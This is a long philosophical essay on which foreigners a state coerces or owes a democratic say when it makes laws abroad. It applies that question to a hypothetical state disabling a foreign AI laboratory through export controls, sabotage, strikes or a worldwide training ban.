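The political scientist Ludvig Beckman denies that a state makes foreigners subject to its power merely by claiming to bind them. In *The Boundaries of Democracy* (Beckman 2023), he argues that democracy is about rules that claim authority over people's conduct. A law that claims authority requires a person to comply without weighing this duty against her other reasons. For the claim to hold, legal institutions must be able to settle what the law requires of her, and no other legal system may overrule them.

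Beckman distinguishes this authority from jurisdiction, which is the legal right to make, apply or enforce rules. International law often allows a state to make rules about conduct abroad, but not normally to enforce them on another state's territory. The other state can also refuse to recognise the rules.

Beckman's main example is Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Spain claimed the right to try crimes against humanity wherever they took place, and in 1998 it issued a warrant for Pinochet while he was in London. British police arrested him, British courts decided whether the warrant was valid, and the British government eventually released him on health grounds. Beckman infers that Pinochet was subject to British authority and not to Spanish authority. He can accept that Pinochet was in custody because of a decision made in Madrid, since on his view Spain greatly influenced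 what happened to Pinochet without having authority over him.

Beckman treats financial penalties in a similar way. American courts imposed a penalty, which he puts at $10 billion, on the French bank BNP Paribas for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank paid, but Beckman says this shows only that it had a strong incentive to pay, since it wanted to keep doing business in the United States. The European Union has forbidden its courts to give effect to some American claims of this kind. Beckman argues that even where a state does not block a foreign law, the law has legal effect there only because that state permits it.

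The distinction is harder to defend when the pressure falls on an individual rather than a bank. Eritrea demands two per cent of the income of its citizens abroad, and withholds services such as passport renewal from those who don't pay. Canada ordered the Eritrean consulate in Toronto to stop collecting the tax, and Sweden declared it illegal. Beckman concludes that Eritreans living abroad are not subject to the tax. But an Eritrean in Stockholm may have to pay it if she wants to go home to see her dying father. If people need a say in government to protect themselves from its power, she needs one almost as much, even though the power over her is only an incentive.

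Beckman's general conclusion is that a state cannot subject anyone outside its territory to its claimed authority. So on his view, foreigners abroad have no claim to a vote, however broadly a state writes its laws.

### A terrorism law for the whole world

Goodin and Arrhenius's clearest example of a law that applies worldwide is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which they describe as forbidding anyone anywhere to give "material support" to terrorists. On that reading, it would cover a shopkeeper in Jakarta who is thinking of lending her van to a cousin who belongs to a banned group.

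On the legal-claim version, she is subject to the law, and so is everyone else, including people who would never help a terrorist. Goodin concluded in 2016 that a state that makes such laws must give the foreigners they bind a vote on them. The coercion version includes her if authorising her arrest counts as coercing her. If Bentham is right that the state must be able to hurt her, her inclusion also depends on whether Indonesia would hand her over.

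On the authority version, she is not subject to American law while she stays in Jakarta. If the Indonesian police arrest her and put her on a plane, they act under Indonesian authority. She becomes subject to American authority only when she lands, so she has no claim to a say in the American law until after it has brought her there.

Beckman also replies that laws of this kind often reach less far than they seem to. Sweden's law against sex with children, for example, covers offences committed anywhere, but Sweden prosecutes only if the suspect is in the country. This is a fair correction to Goodin's claim about numbers, but it doesn't help the shopkeeper much, because a state that waits until she arrives to arrest her has still told her how to behave at home.

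Andrić thinks it is right to give foreigners a claim to vote on such laws. If a state makes rules for people abroad and gives them no say, it governs them without letting them govern themselves. A state that does not want foreign voters can stop making rules for foreigners, but under Goodin's all-affected principle it could not avoid them this way. Andrić allows that there may be good enough reasons to make a worldwide law without a worldwide vote, but he thinks doing so is still a loss in democratic terms.

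This is persuasive for laws backed by real power, but less so for empty claims. Suppose a tiny island passes a law forbidding everyone on earth to eat meat. Few people would feel that the island had denied them self-government, even if, as Goodin and Arrhenius say, it is presumptuous to claim to bind people over whom one has no authority, and doubly presumptuous to do so without giving them a vote. Beckman's insistence on authority explains this reaction, since the island has no authority over them.

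### A secret order to seize someone

Suppose a government secretly orders its agents to abduct a poet who lives abroad. He has never been a citizen of the country and has broken none of its laws, and none of those laws is meant to apply to him. The agents drag him into a van.

Abizadeh's form of the coercion version includes the poet from the moment the government gives the order, but some other forms do not. Goodin and Arrhenius discuss one in which a person is subject to a law if breaking it would expose her to the institutions that enforce it. This form excludes the poet because there was no law he could have obeyed to avoid the van.

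The poet is not subject on the legal-claim version either, since no court could try him for anything. Nor is he subject on the authority version, because the order requires obedience only from the agents and the government has no legal authority where he lives. A statute may well empower the secret service to act abroad, but it gives powers and duties to officials, not to him. So the kidnappers have a claim to a say in the rules they act under, but the poet does not.

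This looks like a serious defect, because a government would take on a duty to include the people it threatens if it published a law and promised them a trial, but not if it simply had them seized. Julius made a similar complaint against Nagel about the case of a cynical colonial governor.

Beckman reasonably replies that the poet's main complaint is the kidnapping, not his lack of a vote on it, and that one vote against millions would not have made the abduction acceptable. Beckman also says that deciding who belongs to the demos does not settle whose interests a decision should take into account. Someone who accepts his version can still condemn the abduction as a violation of the poet's rights.

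The answer works less well if the use of force might be justified. Suppose a government believes a foreign fishing fleet is about to destroy a fish stock that feeds a whole region. Without announcing a ban, it secretly orders its navy to disable the boats in harbour. The crews think the stock is healthy, and they know more about it than the navy does. They can complain about their boats, but they can also complain that nobody listened to them, and this second complaint would remain even if the government were right about the fish. If the government had published a ban first, the legal-claim version would have given the crews a claim to vote on it. It is hard to see why the government's silence should weaken their claim.

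The legal-claim and authority versions may therefore be good accounts of who should vote on laws, but they are incomplete accounts of whom a state must answer to.

### Do these versions include the right people?

Andrić uses two invented countries to test the coercion version and a version based on being legally bound. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code. Lazyland admires it and, to save trouble, passes a law making Bureaucracia's code valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then plans to add a speed limit, which the Lazylanders oppose.

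The new limit will legally bind the Lazylanders, so if being bound is enough, they should have a vote on it in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks they clearly should not. If a man decides to buy whatever hat his neighbour buys, the neighbour does not have to consult him before choosing a red one. The Lazylanders can repeal their own law if they dislike the limit.

In a second version of the story, Lazyland also invites Bureaucracian police to patrol its roads. Bureaucracia now coerces Lazylanders who drive too fast, but Andrić still thinks they have no claim to vote in Bureaucracia. His judgement changes if Bureaucracia declares its code binding in Lazyland and sends its police uninvited, because it then presumes to govern the Lazylanders.

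Andrić rejects a revised principle under which a person should have a vote only if she is normally subject to a state's decisions. The revision gives the right result when Lazyland invites the police. But it wrongly denies the Lazylanders a vote when the police come uninvited, since Bureaucracia does not normally govern them.

The versions give these results, if an authorisation to use force counts as coercion:

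| Case | Coercion | Legal claim | Authority in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper under the terrorism law | Subject | Subject | Not subject |
| The poet under the secret order | Subject | Not subject | Not subject |
| Lazylanders, if they invite the police | Subject | Subject | Not subject |
| Lazylanders, if the police come uninvited | Subject | Subject | Probably not subject |

Beckman's version handles the case of the invitation well, because it holds that foreign rules bind people only through their own legal system. It has more trouble with the case of the uninvited police, because Bureaucracia seems to lack authority in Lazyland as long as Lazyland's courts refuse to recognise the foreign code, even while Bureaucracia's officers are stopping cars there.

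The cases leave open whether the all-subjected principle can be repaired, and by 2022 Andrić himself was offering a new argument for it. A supporter could amend the principle so that a person has no claim if her own people have freely agreed to the foreign state's power over her. It matters that the people themselves agree. In Andrić's story the Lazylanders made the decision, but if a dictator had invited the police, the drivers would have a much better complaint against both governments.

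### Is being subject one way of being affected?

Goodin and Arrhenius conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) that even the best account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties. They think the best solution may be to treat the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

Part of their case, set out in the earlier paper, concerns the attempt to exclude tourists. Miller suggested that outsiders have a claim to a vote if a state applies a significant proportion of its laws to them. But counting laws does not tell us much, since a parliament can put the same ten duties into one long statute or ten short ones. A person may also be subject to only a few of a country's laws, but those few may carry the heaviest penalties. To decide which laws matter enough, we have to ask how they affect her life.

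The other part concerns decisions a government can make without passing a law, such as going to war, leaving a treaty or declaring an emergency. Its citizens surely have as strong a claim to democratic control over a war as over a parking rule, but a principle about who is bound by laws does not explain why.

Treating subjection as one way of being affected would bring in the poet, the fishing crews and the people who drink from the river. It would also bring back the problem that almost everything affects almost everyone. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest that subjection may be an especially important way of being affected. They also mention proposals to give people more say the more a decision affects them, so that someone slightly affected would get only a right to petition and someone greatly affected would get a vote. Under such proposals, someone whom a state plans to seize would presumably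 rank far above someone who will pay slightly more for fish. But this ranking depends on a judgement about how bad it is to be under another's force, and the all-affected principle does not include that judgement.

### Voting only on the laws that reach them

Foreigners could vote only on the laws that apply to them. The shopkeeper would vote on the terrorism law but not on American schools. This would avoid the objection that foreigners would be interfering in matters that are none of their business. Apartheid South Africa also gives good reason to worry about voters whom a law does not bind, since only people who were not black could vote on laws that applied only to black people.

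Taken literally, though, the proposal would require a different list of voters for each law, because only the people under a law could vote on it. It would also have strange results for domestic laws. Britain used to require some foreign residents to register with the police, and under the proposal foreigners alone should have decided whether to keep that rule.

Goodin prefers a permanent institution to a separate vote on each law. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone whom states affect or bind across borders would elect representatives. Purely local matters would stay with local voters, much as in a federation. He wants this tier to deal with many subjects, because one vote each is fair only if people's stakes roughly balance out. In a body that dealt only with shipping, a sailor and a farmer far inland would have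 equal votes, although the sailor had far more to lose.

Americans make up about four per cent of the world's population, so they would be a small minority of the voters on a worldwide terrorism law. The United States might well prefer to limit the law to its own territory, as Andrić says a state is free to do. Secret orders are more difficult, because a government cannot hold a vote on an order and keep it secret. But it could let foreigners help decide the general rules on when its agents may use force abroad, without revealing whom they were about to seize.

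## Whom does a state coerce when it disables a foreign AI project?

Abizadeh and Miller argued about borders, so we can only infer what their tests imply for the AI laboratory in B. The answers depend on details such as who is in the building when a missile hits it and whether anyone warned them.

Besides the laboratory's staff and customers, A's choice may affect the people who work at or live near the data centre in C, and the investors who own the data centre and the laboratory.

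The table applies Abizadeh's conditions for being subject to coercion, because his idea of coercion is broader than Miller's. "Open" means his articles do not settle the question. Penalties for foreigners who sell chips to the laboratory have their own row, because A cannot describe them as a mere refusal to sell.

| What A does | Laboratory staff | Owners | People in or near the data centre | Customers | Other citizens of B and C | Everyone else |
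|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell its own chips | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Punishes foreigners who sell the laboratory chips | No | No | No | No | Only sellers | Only sellers |
| Sabotages the work in secret | Open | Open | Open for its workers | Probably not | No | No |
| Strikes the data centre with people inside | Open | Open | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Strikes it when it is empty | Open | Open | Open for its workers | Probably not | No | No |
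| Threatens publicly to strike it | Probably, if they know | Probably, if they know | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bans such training worldwide | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

### Refusing to sell chips, and punishing others who do

A doesn't coerce the laboratory by keeping its own chips, just as a shopkeeper doesn't coerce a customer by refusing to serve him. But governments seldom own the chips whose sale they block. More often, a company in A wants to sell, the laboratory wants to buy, and the government threatens to punish the company if it does. The government then coerces the company's managers, though they can at least vote against it. The laboratory is a little like a would-be migrant whom a guard keeps away from employers willing to hire her. But the guard will use force on the migrant if she keeps walking, while nobody will use force on an engineer in B because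 her order for chips was blocked.

Suppose a dealer in a fourth country has chips of her own, and A threatens to imprison her if she sells them to the laboratory. She knows about the threat, believes it and has a reason to refuse the sale. Her case meets all of Abizadeh's conditions for being subject to a threat, including the one about force. A can't claim to be deciding only what to do with its own property, and she has no vote in A.

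American export controls go well beyond refusing to sell American goods. Until November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other places, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November also covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides such companies with remote computing above a certain threshold, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the main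 aim as stopping companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of computing in third countries, which is how the laboratory in B uses the data centre in C.

Much of the rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies to dealings between foreigners. According to Holland & Knight, it covers foreign-made products containing the controlled chips, and foreign factories need a licence to hand over certain chips unless the designer has an approved or authorised status. Israeli designers cannot get authorised status, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. Even chips already running in a foreign data centre may need a new American authorisation if the owner starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

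Guidance from BIS in May 2025 reaches further. BIS presumes that the Ascend chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company, needed an American authorisation and never got one. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that the guidance in effect prohibits anyone, American or not, from using, selling or financing them. A Brazilian university that bought Ascend chips from a Chinese seller would therefore risk breaking an American rule.

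A buyer who learns of a restriction before paying has arguably accepted it as part of the deal. The November rule requires suppliers to tell new recipients about the restriction when they sell without a licence. That defence doesn't apply to the Huawei chips or to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. Those data centres have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

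Those restrictions, though, are themselves a refusal to sell. Putting a company on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties that suppliers may need a licence to deal with, is in effect a refusal to sell too. A foreign company could be listed for training an AI model for a Chinese company if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). If a data centre's managers risk nothing worse than losing American chips, nobody has threatened them with force, and Abizadeh's main test doesn't count them as coerced. "Only sellers" in the table therefore means sellers who face something like arrest. Beckman would exclude even those sellers while they stay abroad, because he thinks A has no legal authority there.

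BIS has suspended another rule, the Affiliates Rule, until 10 January 2027. It would extend export restrictions to foreign companies that are not on a government list themselves but are at least half owned by parties that are. American companies with the same owners would be exempt, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Not knowing who owned a customer would not be a full defence for exporters, as Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) points out. This complicates Hayek's idea that a rule doesn't coerce people who can avoid the penalty, because an exporter may be unable to tell that it is breaking this one.

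The United States suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China's government thus influenced an American rule because it had something to trade. A small country's government probably could not have done so.

### Sabotage that touches nobody

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways to sabotage an AI project quietly. Hackers might degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly, or an insider might tamper with the data. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a person's body or restricting where it can move, and none of these methods does either. He says other acts that take away people's options in advance may also be coercive, but does not say which.

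There is a good reason not to count all of them. If A coerces everyone whose options it removes, it also coerces the customers, who can no longer use the system. Coercion would then cover nearly everyone the sabotage affects, and Abizadeh wanted his argument to rest on something narrower. One could add the condition that non-violent interference is coercive only if the state means to stop the person from doing something. A wants the staff to stop training the system but is not trying to stop the customers from doing anything, so this condition would include the staff and exclude the customers.

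Miller's view would leave out the staff as well. Beckman, citing Miller, mentions the claim that a car thief prevents the owner from driving her car but doesn't use coercion or force on her. In the same note, he calls a state's expropriation of property typically coercive. The difference is probably that a government orders the owner to give up the car and sends officers if she refuses, whereas the thief just drives it away. Secret sabotage is more like the theft, so A would coerce people less by secretly sabotaging the project than by ordering the staff to stop and enforcing the order.

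The staff have a stronger complaint that A manipulated them, since Raz's idea of independence rules out manipulation too. Suppose the engineers spend eight months looking for a fault that A's agents planted, then give up because they think their method was wrong. A has decided how they spent those months without their knowing it. This could easily happen because training is unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues note gives saboteurs cover. Abizadeh limits his argument to coercion for methodological reasons, and says he doesn't discount the need to justify manipulation and other forms of power. So his reasons for caring about coercion seem to apply to the deceived engineers even if they were not coerced.

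Sabotage may also involve threats. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "blackmailed insiders". If A's agents threaten to expose an engineer unless he corrupts the data, almost anyone would say they are coercing him. Miller would agree, since the agents are forcing him into one specific act.

### Strikes on full and empty buildings

If state A hits the data centre with a missile during a shift, it uses force on everyone inside. On Abizadeh's account, they are subject to coercion earlier, once A's government has authorised the strike, so the night technician is already subject to it while driving to work.

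The man who lives across the road is a harder case. A isn't trying to stop him from doing anything, and would prefer him to be away that night. Abizadeh's definition of a coercive act still seems to include him, because it refers to an act's normal effect, and being killed removes every option a person has. But Abizadeh explains that force matters because it uses someone's body for purposes that are not his own. That doesn't fit the neighbour, because he is just in the way and A has no use for his body.

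His claim is surely no weaker than the technician's for that reason. The best rule therefore seems to be that force against anyone is coercion, whether or not the state means to stop him from doing something, but that other kinds of interference coerce only the people they are meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. That would put fewer neighbours at risk, but the technicians would still be there.

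A might try to avoid the problem by striking when the building is empty. But if A empties the building by broadcasting a warning, it threatens to kill the people inside unless they leave. That threat of force compels one specific act, so it is coercive even on Miller's definition. A strike clearly avoids force against people only if the building already happens to be empty and the attackers have orders to call off the attack if anyone appears. Such a strike destroys property, and the staff in B lose their machines much as they would through sabotage, except that they know what happened.

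Even then, A has used a missile on C's territory without C's permission. Perhaps no citizen of C was in danger, but the people of C normally decide through their own laws who may demolish a building there. The strike wrongs C as a country, but it doesn't obviously coerce each of its citizens.

### Threats to people who cannot obey them

Suppose A says publicly that it will destroy the data centre unless the laboratory stops. On Abizadeh's account, a threat subjects a person to coercion only if she knows of it and believes it. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on such knowledge and belief, since they say each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. But governments might share that knowledge privately. An engineer who has never heard of the threat is not subject to it, though she may be subject to an order to use force against her.

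The force would not fall on the engineers who do know about it, but on other people in another country. Read strictly, Abizadeh's test doesn't cover these engineers, because it refers to force against the person who receives the threat. But a robber who points a gun at a cashier and tells the manager to open the safe has coerced the manager. Abizadeh can accept this, since he offers his test as one sufficient condition, not the only one.

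The technicians in C are in the cashier's position. Whether A carries out its threat depends on what the laboratory does, and perhaps nothing the technicians do at work will make them safer. A is not trying to persuade them, so the conditions for a coercive threat don't quite apply to them, but they are still subject to coercion if A has authorised its forces to attack the building. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention threats against assets unrelated to AI. If A threatened B's main port, the dockers would be in the same position as the technicians, despite having no connection to the laboratory.

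### A law for everyone on earth

A's last option, a worldwide ban on training systems above a certain limit, resembles a border law because people can break it without first entering the country that made it. On Abizadeh's account, the ban would therefore coerce even a shepherd in Mongolia who has no interest in computers, just as American border law coerces a Zambian who has no interest in America.

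The Zambian, though, could set off for the American border tomorrow, even if he never will. The shepherd could not train a system above the limit even if he tried, because he would need thousands of chips and the money to run them. On Abizadeh's own definition, an authorisation to use force is coercive only if its normal effect is to deprive a person of something "she otherwise could have" done. A's law does not deprive the shepherd of anything he could otherwise have done.

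The number of people the law subjects to coercion may therefore depend on how high the limit is and how much computing costs. If a student can reach the limit with a rented server, nearly everyone is subject to it. If only a few dozen companies can, the limit mostly concerns people who could found, fund, work for or supply one, which is still a large number. Abizadeh could reply that poverty shouldn't remove a person's standing, since a man too poor to travel is still subject to border law. That seems right about travel, since he could go alone if someone lent him the fare, but it is less persuasive about an activity that takes a whole company.

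State A must also be able to carry out its threat. If it can never arrest anyone inside a rival nuclear power, people there are subject to its law only when they travel abroad or when their own government agrees to enforce it.

### Miller's case for A

Miller's distinction between coercion and prevention arguably suits the laboratory better than it suits migrants. A forbids the staff to do one thing, which it believes to be very dangerous. They can still train smaller systems, teach, or work for a company that designs medicines, and A doesn't care which they choose. With their skills, most will find jobs quickly. An engineer in B loses one project, which is a smaller loss than a would-be migrant may suffer if she can't live with her husband. If Miller is right that a state can prevent an act without owing the person a say, A owes the engineers no more than good reasons.

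This argument is convincing when A uses no force. If A only refuses to sell chips, the engineers seem to have no claim to a say in that decision, provided they have plenty of other things they could do. The argument is less convincing when A threatens to jail or kill them. Their other job offers don't make that threat any less coercive, as the example of Jane threatening to kill Peter over a Thai restaurant showed.

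A may also want to do more than stop the laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of attack gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". If A tells B to admit its inspectors or lose the data centre, it is forcing B into a specific course of action, which Miller counts as coercion rather than prevention. States that rely on deterrence will often want inspections, because otherwise they have to guess what their rivals are building. So Miller's defence covers a narrower policy than the one Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

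### Can a country do without advanced AI?

Miller makes an exception for people left without adequate options. This exception hardly matters for the laboratory's staff, but A may be keeping everyone in B out of a whole technology. A country has no life of its own to lead, so the test has to be whether the people who live there still have adequate options.

At present most of them would. A country without the most powerful AI systems can still have schools, hospitals and a functioning economy, and its people can often use systems from elsewhere. Companies restricted by the American rule of November 2026 can still rent computing below the threshold, and BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

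But A's fears may imply a different answer about the future. Hendrycks and colleagues think that advanced chips may define a nation's power, and that countries with more of them could outcompete the rest. They also suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Suppose A believes this and stops B's laboratory while continuing its own project. The belief that makes B's project seem worth stopping also implies that B's people will end up at A's mercy. If A thinks the technology will decide who rules the world, it can't comfortably tell B's people that they have plenty of other options.

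Whether Miller's exception applies therefore depends largely on what A does at home. If A accepts the same limit, nobody gains that kind of power over B, and B's people lose only what they might have gained from the system. If A exempts itself but shares the benefits, B's people may have adequate options but would depend on A's continuing goodwill, like the happy servant. If A exempts itself and keeps the benefits, and the predictions about AI are right, then under Miller's exception A seems to be coercing B's people and to owe them a democratic justification. The same could be true if several countries each restricted B a little, as with the refugee whom ten countries turn away.

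### Threatening a company or a government

A will probably address its threats to the laboratory as a company, or to B's government, rather than to individuals. It isn't obvious that coercing a group coerces its members. If a gangster threatens to break a football club chairman's legs unless the team loses the final, he coerces the chairman but not the club's supporters, even though he deprives them of an honest match.

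A company has no body, so nobody can use force against it, and it has no autonomy in the sense that concerned Raz. If A threatens the laboratory with a fine that would cost each small shareholder the price of lunch, it pressures the company without coercing the shareholders, but if it threatens the directors with prison, it coerces the directors. To apply Abizadeh's argument, we therefore have to identify the people who would suffer the threatened harm.

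It also matters who can decide whether to give in. A director who may go to prison and can shut the project down is in the usual position of someone under threat. A large shareholder may have some influence over the decision while risking only money. The technician in C bears the risk but has no say in the decision. If we asked only who can comply, we would miss the technician, although she has the strongest claim.

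Threats against governments are more complicated, because citizens have an interest in governing themselves. Suppose state A threatens state B with trade restrictions unless B closes an AI laboratory, and B's police then lock the doors. The police coerce the staff under B's law. Most other citizens of B suffer no force, but A has overruled their government on a matter they might have voted on. The value of self-government, which Miller uses to defend a state's control of its borders, therefore counts against A. B's citizens can complain that A has interfered with their self-government even if it has not coerced any of them individually.

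B's citizens have a stronger complaint if B is a democracy, because under a dictator they had no control over the laboratory for A to take away. But a threat to bomb B's power stations would subject the dictator's people to force without giving them any way to comply, so they would have the same complaint as the technicians.

The United States may put governments under similar pressure. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and could respond with measures that include import restrictions. If it restricted imports from Thailand, a Thai furniture maker might lose her job because an official in Bangkok had failed to inspect a data centre. She would suffer for a decision she had no part in, though nobody would have used or threatened force against her. Abizadeh's premises would not give her a say in the American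 rule, but the all-affected principle would.

### Customers, neighbours and the shepherd

The two principles about who belongs to the demos differ most clearly over the customers. The all-affected principle includes them, but the all-subjected principle leaves them out unless A passes its worldwide law.

Beckman gives an example that supports leaving them out. If a country raises its safety standards for factory workers, its exports cost more and foreign shoppers pay the difference. Few people think the shoppers should therefore have had a vote on factory safety. The legal scholar Austen Parrish, by contrast, objects that American regulation of foreign companies forces foreigners to bear its costs when they have almost no power to change it. Beckman replies that an incidental cost of a law is different from a penalty that the law requires someone to pay. The customers' loss is clearly an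 incidental cost.

That answer is good for a customer who has to plan his holidays another way, but less satisfactory for a blind woman who relies on the system to read her post, if no other service does it as well. She may lose more than an engineer who finds a new job within a month, but Abizadeh can't count her among the coerced based on her loss alone.

The worldwide law probably does coerce her, because it forbids everyone, including her, to train a system above the limit. That gives her some claim to a say, though the reason is odd, since she never wanted to train anything. She cares about losing the service, and that loss is the same whether A uses the law or sabotage, yet her claim depends on which one A chooses.

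The shepherd's case is the reverse of hers, because the all-subjected principle includes him if the worldwide law subjects him to coercion, even though the law makes no difference to his life. The all-affected principle would exclude him, unless the laboratory's system is as dangerous as A believes. The neighbour across from the data centre has a claim under both principles, at least if any force that A authorises against him counts as coercion. But if A decides to strike, he is the person A is least likely to consult, since telling him would warn the laboratory.

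## Can an election at home authorise the coercion of foreigners?

If anyone asks why they consulted nobody in B or C, A's ministers can answer that they promised voters they would stop dangerous AI projects, and won. But an election does several things, and some of them concern only the people who could vote in it.

### What voters give a government

Voters authorise particular people to act for them. This matters to foreigners too, because it makes the sabotage of the laboratory an act of A rather than of a rich private citizen. If the ministers are wrong, people in B can demand compensation from A as a country. But an agent gets her powers from whoever appoints her. A woman can authorise a solicitor to sell her own house but not her neighbour's.

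Voters can also remove a government, which gives ministers a reason to be careful with them. Ministers don't have that reason to be careful with the staff in B, who cannot vote them out.

Many democrats think that a fair democratic process gives citizens a duty to obey even laws they voted against. Shmuel Nili, in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017), quotes the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's explanation. If someone asks why she should obey a law, we can sometimes answer that it came from "procedures in which all of us had an equal say", and that she fails to respect our equality if she disobeys. This is a good answer to a citizen of A who voted for the losing party, but not to an engineer in B, who had no say in A's election. The engineer may still have other reasons to stop work, such as the danger of the system.

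Even at home, an election is only part of what makes a government democratic. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that democracy also requires ways to contest what a government does. He thinks few of us would call a regime democratic if it held faultless elections but had no viable opposition or independent courts. A state can let foreigners contest its decisions more easily than it can let them vote, since a court in A could hear the engineer's case even if she had no vote there. If A's ministers want to tell her that they act democratically, a court open to her would be better evidence than the election result.

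### One per cent of the world

A's 300 million people are 3.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion, and the 80 million who voted for the winner are 1 per cent. One could argue from these figures that 1 per cent of humanity has no right to decide for the rest.

If A needs authority over the laboratory's 2,000 staff, the relevant number is how many of them could vote in its election, which is none unless some are citizens of A. A's share of the world's population doesn't settle the matter. A village of 400 people that votes to mend its bridge is a far smaller share, and nobody elsewhere has grounds to complain. If A had 4 billion people, its election would still have given the laboratory's staff no say.

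Adding these 2,000 people to A's electorate would do little for them, since they would be voting among 150 million. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that people who want to include an outside group usually assume its votes will change the outcome in its favour. The majority may instead vote as before, or harden its position when new voters challenge it.

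### Why an electorate might need a border

A has good democratic reasons to keep its electorate as it is. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the demos should match the territory of a state because this best serves political equality, which she regards as part of what democracy is. Political equality requires equal votes and roughly equal chances to influence decisions, and those chances depend on money, information and the motivation to take part. A state can affect all three, for example by protecting free speech and taxing the rich to help the poor.

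It can do this only if its people have some solidarity, by which Song means they give weight to one another's interests for their own sake. Voters with solidarity are more willing to listen and to pay for benefits they won't receive. They may also give way on one issue because they expect others to give way on the next.

An electorate of everyone whom a decision coerces or affects would make this much harder. It might be enormous, and people have less reason to vote when their votes are unlikely to matter. (Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta.) The electorate would also change with every decision. If A sabotaged one laboratory in March and another in June, each decision would need different voters, who would have little reason to compromise with people they might never vote with again. Politicians wouldn't know in advance whom they had to answer to. Song expects people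 to argue mostly about who could vote, leaving little time for the issue itself. A's officials would also have to list the people whom A was about to sabotage. Theuns adds, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, that no objective test can settle who counts as coerced or affected, so deciding this is itself a political act.

In "Democracy's Domain" (2009), Miller connected the boundaries of a demos to the kind of democracy we want, and he develops the point in the 2020 article. In a stable electorate that decides many issues, most people can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. Solidarity also makes people more willing to obey laws they dislike and to look for policies that everyone can accept. The more we expect citizens to deliberate, and not just vote, the more solidarity they need. On some views, this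 solidarity requires an identity they shared before they started governing themselves together.

Song and Miller together make a strong case against giving the engineers in B a vote in A's general elections. One objection is that A is already far too large for much solidarity. Song accepts that big states do badly on political equality, but she seems right to reply that this is no reason to make the problem worse by enlarging the electorate.

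### The people left outside

Neither concludes that a state may do as it likes to the people it leaves out. Song wants states to limit the harm they do abroad through treaties. She also discusses ways to give outsiders a voice, including Miller's 2009 proposal for "external representation". A state about to coerce another country's citizens would let that country's representatives speak, but not vote, in its legislature. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter has suggested that pairs of states exchange seats in their parliaments, possibly with votes on some issues.

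A representative from B might change some minds in A's parliament, particularly among members who knew little about the laboratory. But Song warns that powerful states could treat such representatives as tokens. She adds that a voice without a vote doesn't satisfy Abizadeh's principle, because the people under a state's power should at least have an equal say in deciding how much say each of them gets. A would also be very unlikely to invite a speaker from B to a debate about secretly sabotaging a laboratory in B.

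Miller's own view of extraterritorial laws is even less helpful to A. He distinguishes three things about any democratic body:

- its constituency, meaning who takes part in its decisions
- its domain, meaning where and to whom those decisions apply
- its scope, meaning which issues it may decide

He thinks all three should ideally fit together. Oxford City Council, for example, may decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services there. Presumably it also couldn't take over rubbish collection in Reading, however large its majority.

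When a state bans people everywhere from training certain AI systems, the ban binds far more people than the state's constituency includes. Abizadeh would enlarge the constituency, while Miller would reduce the number of people bound. Miller calls such laws "democratically unjustifiable extensions of the domain of decision-making", unless a state needs them to defend itself, and thinks states should make reciprocal arrangements instead.

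The case for a bounded demos therefore helps A's ministers less than they might hope. If the engineers don't belong in A's electorate because they live under other institutions and don't share in the solidarity of A's citizens, those are also reasons to doubt that A's electorate should make decisions for them.

### Acting in defence of one's own voters

Miller's exception for self-defence suggests a better argument for the mandate, because A could rely on it without claiming any authority over the engineers. A man may push away an attacker, or hire a bodyguard to do it, even though the attacker had no vote in the decision. The people of A may likewise have a right to defend themselves against the laboratory's system, and an election may be how they appoint others to do it.

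This resembles Wellman's view that people may coerce others, without those others' democratic approval, to protect things over which they have a privileged position, such as their property. Nili objects that Wellman assumes this privileged position without defending it. The objection has less force here, since hardly anyone doubts that people have a special claim over their own lives. But A's right depends on the danger being real, and the ministers and the laboratory disagree about whether it is. If it isn't, an election in A doesn't justify the coercion, just as a bodyguard's employment contract doesn't justify breaking the arm of a man who was reaching for his phone.

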